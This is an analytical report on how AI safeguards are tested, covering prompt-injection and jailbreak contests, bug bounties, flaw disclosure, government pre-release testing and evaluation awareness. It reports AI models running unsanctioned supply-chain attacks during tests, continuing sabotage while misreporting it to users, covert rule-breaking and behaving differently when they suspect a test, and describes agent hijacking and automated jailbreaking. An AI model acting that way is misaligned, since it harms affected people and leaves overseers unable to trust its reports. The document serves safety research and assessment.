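*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next contest, in which an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final message to the user from revealing it. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants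 showed no sign of running out of attacks.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 of these attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. The 2025 contest showed a similar pattern. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how far attacks carry over, but the asymmetry is still large enough to take seriously. Buyers of a weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that have beaten stronger ones, and developers of well-defended models should warn competitors when a new attack succeeds.

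The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant so that people would not all attack the most famous model. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. In the 2025 contest, an AI system judged submissions first, and participants could appeal to human experts from AISI. This is better than letting the developer decide every dispute.

A challenge with many participants can still give a false sense of coverage. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, the largest in 21 of the 41. A different participant wrote all the attacks in each of the top four groups, and without those four people the models would have looked noticeably safer.

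After the contest, each developer received the attacks on its own models, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full set. Sharing the attacks helps developers fix their models, but it also turns the attacks into development data, so Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios for each round. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bounty on agents in software that companies deploy. That should remove one weakness of the earlier contests, which used simulated jobs and gave attackers more information than they would normally have.

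### Whom to admit and how much to pay

Open entry brings in people a selection panel would not have chosen, but the organiser may know almost nothing about them. If 339 strangers find no jailbreak, the safeguards may be strong or the participants may all be beginners. Inviting people lets the organiser check their skills and keep dangerous answers away from unknown users, which matters especially in biology. But it excludes anyone who won't give their name and affiliation or wait for approval. An invited round can support a claim about people with the same background as the participants if the organiser publishes how it chose those participants.

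The advertised prize is a poor guide to what participants typically earn. Excluding survey payments, Anthropic's invited round paid about $20 per estimated hour, and its public demo paid about $15. Each of the two Gray Swan prize pools works out at about $86 per participant, and many participants presumably received nothing. An experienced security specialist can earn far more from ordinary contract work, so these programmes depend heavily on participants being curious or wanting to build a reputation.

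Entrants are especially unsure of being paid when only the first to succeed wins a prize. Someone who expects to spend 100 hours for a one-in-twenty chance of winning $25,000 would earn $12.50 an hour on average. Doubling the prize doubles that figure, unless it also attracts more competitors. Once someone wins, the others have little reason to continue, so the organiser learns that a jailbreak exists but not how many there are.

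The organiser also competes with other buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. A bounty that receives no jailbreaks therefore shows only that nobody both found one and chose to submit it on the terms offered.

### What to reward and how long to run

Paying only for universal jailbreaks focuses effort on the most serious failures. But a participant who gets answers to six of eight questions then has no reason to report them, and the developer never learns how close the attack came. Paying for each question answered, as Anthropic did in 2024, produces a fuller record, though people may collect easy partial rewards instead of attempting a universal jailbreak. OpenAI gives partial awards at its discretion, which makes them a weak incentive. A sensible compromise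 is to reserve most of the money for universal jailbreaks, fix a smaller payment for partial ones in advance, and publish how many attacks reached each level.

The payment threshold also limits what participants reveal. Anthropic's 2024 bounty paid in full for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some participants might have found stronger attacks if paid to continue. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail.

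A short contest on a frozen system gives buyers a result for a specific version. A standing programme gives people more time and catches attacks invented after release, but the developer will keep changing the safeguards, so a year with few reports may cover a dozen different systems. A developer that can afford both should run a fixed contest before release and keep a reporting channel open afterwards.

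Neither a jailbreak challenge nor a bug bounty can replace the 22 hired testers in the plan for version 4.2. The plan depends on every tester completing 100 hours, and bounty participants leave when they lose interest. A bounty could still add to the evidence, because a single success by a non-specialist would disprove the common assumption that only specialists can break the system.

### Confidentiality, grading and legal risk

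Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that existing bounties silence participants. According to them, Anthropic forbids participants in its programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's biology bounties place all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. It's also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

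Some secrecy is clearly justified, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after a fix. They object to confidentiality agreements that never expire and cover even a general description of the finding. They want participants to be able to outline their work after a fix or a set delay, and to inform governments and other affected developers immediately.

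Their case is strongest where a company wants credit for a clean result. If participants cannot say whether they succeeded, the public learns nothing from their silence. The terms may also drive away the best people. The evidence for this is thin, mostly critical comments on Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a person who was interested in the subject but called the agreement "a lot to ask". But an organiser cannot count the people who never apply, so it should take even weak evidence seriously.

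Anthropic's unpaid reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement, so looser terms are possible. The company may have good reasons to treat biology more cautiously, but they don't explain why participants should be unable to say that a flaw existed once it has been repaired.

As with hired red teams, developers usually grade the submissions themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing the criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and letting participants appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve overruling the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Detailed criteria make it easier to write answers that satisfy the grader, as happened in 2024, so human specialists would still need to read the winning submissions.

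Outside an approved programme, researchers may break a company's terms of use by testing for harmful answers. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Many companies offer one for ordinary security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it may not cover jailbreaks. Researchers with employers and reputations to protect have the most to lose, so weak legal protection is likely to deter the careful professionals developers most want to hear from.

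### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks and prompt injections do not qualify. Google considers a programme built around individual flaws unsuitable for these problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report them through its products instead.

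Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments described earlier support this claim for variants of known strategies, but Google is right that such repairs leave the underlying weakness in place.

That may be a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but researchers still need a proper way to report one. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's product feedback, they found nowhere to describe an attack method and no way to track a report. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

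The problem extends beyond the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

### Borrowing from software security

Software companies have long handled security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to fix it, and may then publish. In September 2025 AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both bodies thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could help, much as vulnerability disclosure has helped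 make ordinary software more secure.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) takes a much harsher view, arguing that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security are "doomed to fail". It lists the question of who owns a vulnerability among the unresolved problems. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, for example, no single company is clearly responsible for fixing it or entitled to keep it secret. This is a real difficulty, but software security has dealt with a similar one, flaws in shared code, through a neutral coordinator.

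Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak report also needs to state how often the harmful output appears, which an ordinary bug report may not. Many attacks that had succeeded once failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends reporting this frequency along with the system, the time and the steps needed to reproduce the output.

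FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, lets people fill in one form to send such a report to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often don't know what to report or to whom, and that recipients rarely pass reports on. Reports sent through the tool can also go to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software repairs between companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff can review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers.

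Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that, at its launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearing house to go further by grading submissions, setting deadlines for repairs, paying finders from a fund supplied by the developers, and publishing how long each company took. Until something like that exists, a buyer can ask a developer how many people took part in its bounties, how many jailbreaks they reported at each level of severity, and how many of those reports the developer rejected.

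## Testing by government institutes before release

Government institutes can attack a model before its public release. They can do so with more access than a bounty participant has, and they have no product to sell. The best known are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Developers submit models voluntarily, so the institutes test only what companies choose to share before release.

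### What the institutes are and what they can compel

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its purpose is to keep advances in AI from catching Britain and the world off guard. It supplies policymakers with evidence and technical tools, but it is not a regulator. In October 2026 it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

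AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on voluntary agreements. In December 2025 it announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing. A developer can still refuse a test or hand over a model too late for thorough testing.

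CAISI was also founded in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It also works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

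By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order in late September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before deployment. The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

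Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that governments have largely not created review systems for AI like those for medicines or cars. A developer can therefore release a model whatever a government institute finds when testing it.

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download the files. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Institutes can test closed models through the public product, but they need the developer's help to test before release or to get more access than customers have.

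### From request to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how AISI ran tests in its first year. AISI chose models likely to match or beat the best available, using the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous systems.

Before it receives a model, AISI designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. This makes it harder to choose a convenient measure after seeing the results. Testers finalize the prompts later because they have to adapt them to the model. AISI involves outside advisers in the review, but it does not describe any arrangement for publishing its plans, so a reader usually can't check the report against them.

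AISI needs two versions of the model: the one the developer will release and a "helpful-only" one that has not been trained to refuse. It also asks to switch the other safeguards on and off, train the model further, and discuss results with the developer's own testers. But it wants guarantees that the developer will not log its prompts. These requests conflict, because any technical conversation that helps AISI attack the safeguards can also reveal its methods to the developer.

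The depth of the test depends on the first results:

| Tier | What AISI does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

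At these speeds, the five days that outside evaluators now sometimes get would allow little more than the light tier. The rule for moving up a tier is also poorly suited to safeguards, because AISI starts the standard tier when automated tests suggest that a model has become more capable in a worrying field. A model with the same capabilities as its predecessor but weaker safeguards might never trigger it. AISI called the tiers a work in progress, and it later worked with OpenAI without waiting for an individual launch.

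Institutes can gain time by doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. AISI was considering this in 2024 but said that nobody had worked out how to define "similar". The problem is worse for safeguards than for capabilities, because a company can change a classifier's threshold in the last week before launch. The released model could then be much harder or easier to jailbreak than a proxy with almost identical capabilities.

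AISI reports its findings to the developer before release, though it was still working out how to share those that touch on national security. Publication is a separate decision. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of AISI's 2026 posts about individual new models concern their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI published AISI's safeguard results for GPT-5.6 in its system card. A buyer who wants to know how a model's safeguards performed in a government test may have only the developer's summary.

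### The 2025 tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed public account of a government safeguard test comes from OpenAI. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for such misuse. OpenAI turned off account bans, and sometimes other protections, so that AISI could attack one part of the system at a time.

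The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This went on through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. Several of the flaws were in how OpenAI had connected the system's parts, so harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Someone testing the classifier alone would have missed these flaws, however good the attacks, because the classifier never received the material.

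OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. This was sensible engineering, but it made the jailbreaks a development set.

According to OpenAI, AISI believes that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end of the exercise, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing one. This is plausible, but the exercise did not test it because bans were turned off for AISI. A patient attacker might avoid a ban by spreading the work over several accounts.

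CAISI tested for a different danger, that an outsider could take over an AI agent while it was working for someone else. It had early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the product after release. It found two new security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

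OpenAI fixed these flaws within one business day. Buyers should not expect jailbreaks to be fixed as quickly. A programmer can often fix a specific hole in ordinary software permanently, but OpenAI and AISI were still working together on the biological safeguards after three months. The CAISI work is also a good argument for mixed teams, because the attack required both conventional security skills and knowledge of how AI agents fail.

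Anthropic published its own account on the same day as OpenAI. It gave both institutes access to Claude at different stages of development and to its safeguard classifiers, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. The institutes found several prompt injection attacks and a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. This is strong evidence that the testers found something important, since a company is unlikely to do that much work for show.

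However, both companies chose what to disclose, and both benefit from being seen to cooperate. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work for three other campaigns that tested its biological safeguards, but it does not say how many people AISI assigned or how many hours they worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long AISI's last universal jailbreak took.

### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a better source on effort, although it does not name the two models it compared to find a 40-fold increase. They are probably the two that Davies described in his talk, where the first took 10 minutes to break and the second took seven hours.

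The increase is real progress, but AISI says it applies only to certain kinds of malicious request and to the models with the strongest safeguards. Other models remained easier to break. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023 and found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested.

The seven-hour figure is not directly comparable to the claim that version 4.2 can withstand a skilled outsider for 100 hours, because AISI's experts often have inside information that an outsider lacks.

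Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Building such a tool takes skilled people a long time, but running it again mostly takes computing power. A developer that reports only the hours a human needs will overstate how much effort an attacker with the tool needs.

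AISI's later results do not show a consistent trend, since its testers often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6. Safeguards may still have been improving, though. Cyber misuse may be harder for classifiers to recognise than biological misuse, because so many legitimate programmers ask similar questions.

### When a government test is not a test of safeguards

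On 28 September 2026 AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra under a headline about unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in full simulation, a pre-release version of Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to do so, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

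The 29.2% figure is AISI's measure of the model's conduct, meaning what it does on its own initiative while pursuing an assigned task. It is not an attack success rate, because no user was trying to get past a safeguard. Turning the classifiers off makes sense for measuring conduct, since they might have interrupted the runs and hidden what the model tends to do.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers. A company that plans to give Astra access to its software has reason to take the 29.2% rate seriously, though it could be lower with the classifiers on. The rate is almost no help in judging whether criminals could jailbreak Astra.

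A low rate would not have settled the question of conduct either. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

In December AISI published a capability test, Zero Energy, that was just as easy to misread. It simulates the well-defended computer network of a fictional company, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research section. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

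AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled, so they show what someone could do with Astra after getting past the safeguards completely, but not how hard it would be to get past them. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has tighter protections against high-risk cyber requests. Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether those protections work.

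The capability result may understate or overstate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or larger budgets could improve it. But the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. This happened even though AISI had spent five months on the test with help from a security company, and Britain's NCSC had helped review the network's security design, which suggests that government tests need independent checking as much as private ones do.

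Readers can usually tell which kind of test a report describes by checking whether the safeguards were on and whether the testers asked the model to carry out the harmful act.

| AISI's test | Safeguards | Did the testers ask for the harmful act? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Mostly on, bans off | Yes | Safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | On | Yes | Safeguards |
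| GPT-6 Astra, published September 2026 | Cyber classifiers off | No | Conduct |
| Two Astra models, published December 2026 | Off | Yes | Capability |

### The access dispute of 2026

AISI's dependence on goodwill became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

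On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new advanced model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

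The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The change came 17 days after Politico's story, and the whole testing window before a launch can be shorter than that. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had all come out on 22 September. If the companies complied with the request for those models, AISI could not have tested them before release.

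Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so the number of models it missed is unclear. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

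By December AISI was again publishing results from a pre-release OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and planning to try other companies' models on Zero Energy. Its access to pre-release models has therefore at least partly recovered, but it still has no right to that access. The September dispute also showed that a developer's consent may not be enough if the US government objects.

AISI has also had safety problems. From 25 to 28 July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, and in 19 cases AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes some of these actions as aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts to target them failed, and AISI knows of no harm. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and approached the maintainer of an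 open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

AISI disclosed the incident in early August. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests and said that work remained. An institute that asks for models with their safeguards off has to contain them better than AISI did. Until the institute can show that it does, developers have a fair reason to delay sharing their most dangerous models, though they may also use that reason as an excuse.

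### How much weight to give a government test

Governments know things about weapons and attackers that private testers don't. That knowledge is most useful for deciding what to test for. A private chemist can judge whether an answer is correct, but an official with access to intelligence may know which step real groups have failed at, and therefore which correct answers would help them most. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. But an institute can't fully publish findings based on secret information, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

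The institutes don't sell models, but their governments have an interest in the industry's success. CAISI's mandate includes making American AI more competitive. Britain wants AI investment, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help build up a domestic industry of AI testers. An institute that needs a company's invitation to test its next model also has a reason to be tactful about the current one. These incentives don't show that either institute has softened a finding, and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 were unflattering. But they are a reason to prefer reports in the institute's own words.

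Political control is tighter in the United States. CNA says that in October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers. One is Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies to withhold models from AISI. The move might give the testers more influence over what the government does with their findings, but it would also make it harder for them to publish something that embarrasses the administration.

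Even when everyone acts in good faith, failing to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence that safeguards work if the testing window is short. Suppose AISI assigned two people to version 4.2 for three weeks, long enough for each to complete 100 hours. If one in ten people of their skill could find a universal jailbreak in that time, there would be an 81% chance that both testers failed. AISI's inside access should make its testers more likely to succeed than ordinary outsiders, so their failure would be stronger evidence that outsiders would also fail than this calculation suggests. But people with different habits might try attacks that these two testers would miss.

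The institute's role in repairs is the hardest limit to remove. AISI has described itself as a constructive partner to developers, and in 2024 it considered the science of evaluation too new for its tests to serve as certification. Its 2025 work with OpenAI fits that description and probably made ChatGPT safer than testing without feedback would have. But after three months of weekly meetings, AISI's testers were no longer a fresh red team, because OpenAI had rebuilt its safeguards around their findings.

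An institute could do both jobs by holding back some of its staff to test the frozen version as a fresh team. AISI might be able to afford this for a few important models. CAISI would find it much harder on $10 million a year.

A private buyer has to rely on what the developer discloses. Suppose the system card for version 4.2 says that AISI "tested our safeguards and helped us strengthen them". AISI may have attacked a January prototype with bans turned off and reported a dozen flaws. The developer may then have retrained its classifiers and frozen the product on 1 March. The statement would be true even though no government tester had attacked the version on sale. The buyer should ask when AISI last tested the product, which version it tested, which safeguards were on, what it found, and what the developer changed afterwards.

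## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Even an assessor who is fully independent of the developer can get a misleading result, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. The ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, does little harm to some checks but can invalidate others.

### Outside attackers and the model's own conduct

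When a red team tests safeguards against misuse, the adversary is a person, and the model receives only what that person types. If a red teamer's jailbreak works, a criminal who types the same words into the same system will usually get a similar answer, whether or not the model detects the test. A test that finds no failures is less reliable evidence, because a model might refuse a tidy prompt that looks like a test question but answer a real attacker's rambling version. This is mostly a weakness of fixed test sets, because skilled red teamers already write like attackers.

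A test of the model's own conduct, such as AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, has no outside adversary. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the assessor learns little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of tasks it takes to be real and 0.5% of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real tasks, the assessor will measure a violation rate of 1.4%, while the rate in real tasks will be 4.55%. A second institute with entirely new scenarios would get the same underestimate if the model suspected a test just as often.

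*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might behave differently under test. The model may have learned habits that happen to fit test-like text, or it may use clues that it is being tested to pursue different aims in different settings. Behaviour inside the test can't show which reason applies, so running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

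### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI of covert rule-breaking, such as lying or secretly doing poor work. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to cite and apply written rules against deception, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models mentioned an evaluation more often in the reasoning they wrote before acting, up from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

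A much larger rise appeared in an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to make a model more capable and included no safety training. The share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% in an early copy of the model to 20.6% in a late one. This is only one run, but it suggests that developers can produce evaluation awareness without trying to.

AISI has measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They counted how often each model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test. They also asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.

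A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Mentioning a test also doesn't mean a model had settled on the belief that it was in one, since the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

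These rates also depend on which attempts are counted. The AI system that ran AISI's scenarios could rewind a conversation when the model became suspicious and try a different approach. A report that counts only the final attempt will therefore show less suspicion than one that counts every attempt.

AISI tested four newer Claude models on 297 scenarios and published the results in April 2026 in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It found no spontaneous sabotage by any of them, but all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. AISI says it can't rule out that this awareness affected their behaviour.

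A companion test started each model partway through a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match the account it gave the user. AISI acknowledges that this situation is less natural, but a buyer who saw only the clean result would not have learned about the continued sabotage or the mismatched accounts.

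Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, cover signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its writing. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scored the findings. The judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

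As cheema rightly complains, the card offers little or no estimate of how these choices changed the model's behaviour. Readers learn that awareness influenced many transcripts, but not whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous, which anyone relying on the audit needs to know.

Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can tell when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

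### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its written guidance. If developers could achieve it reliably, a model's awareness of being tested would no longer matter, but the evidence so far is mixed.

The best support for this reply comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in a safety test and in similar moments of real use. The test checked whether AI agents respected warnings they came across while working. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5%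 of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a planted one. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

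This finding is convenient for OpenAI, since it implies that its products behave better than its tests indicate. The test and real cases also match only roughly. But the follow-up experiment doesn't depend on how well they match, and it shows that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better.

Apollo Research, by contrast, found that reasoning about being evaluated caused o3 to take fewer covert actions, so part of the fall in its covert action rate from 13% to 0.4% may reflect recognition of the test. Models still sometimes misbehaved after correctly guessing the test's purpose.

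The effect can also change from one version of a model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small test that added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an assessor who found that awareness hardly affected Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

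Differences between developers' models can be just as large. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment on ten mostly older models. They followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The difference was about 5 points for some models and 50 for others. Being told about monitoring is not the same as noticing a test, but the range is a good reason to measure the effect separately for each model.

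### Cheating on the test

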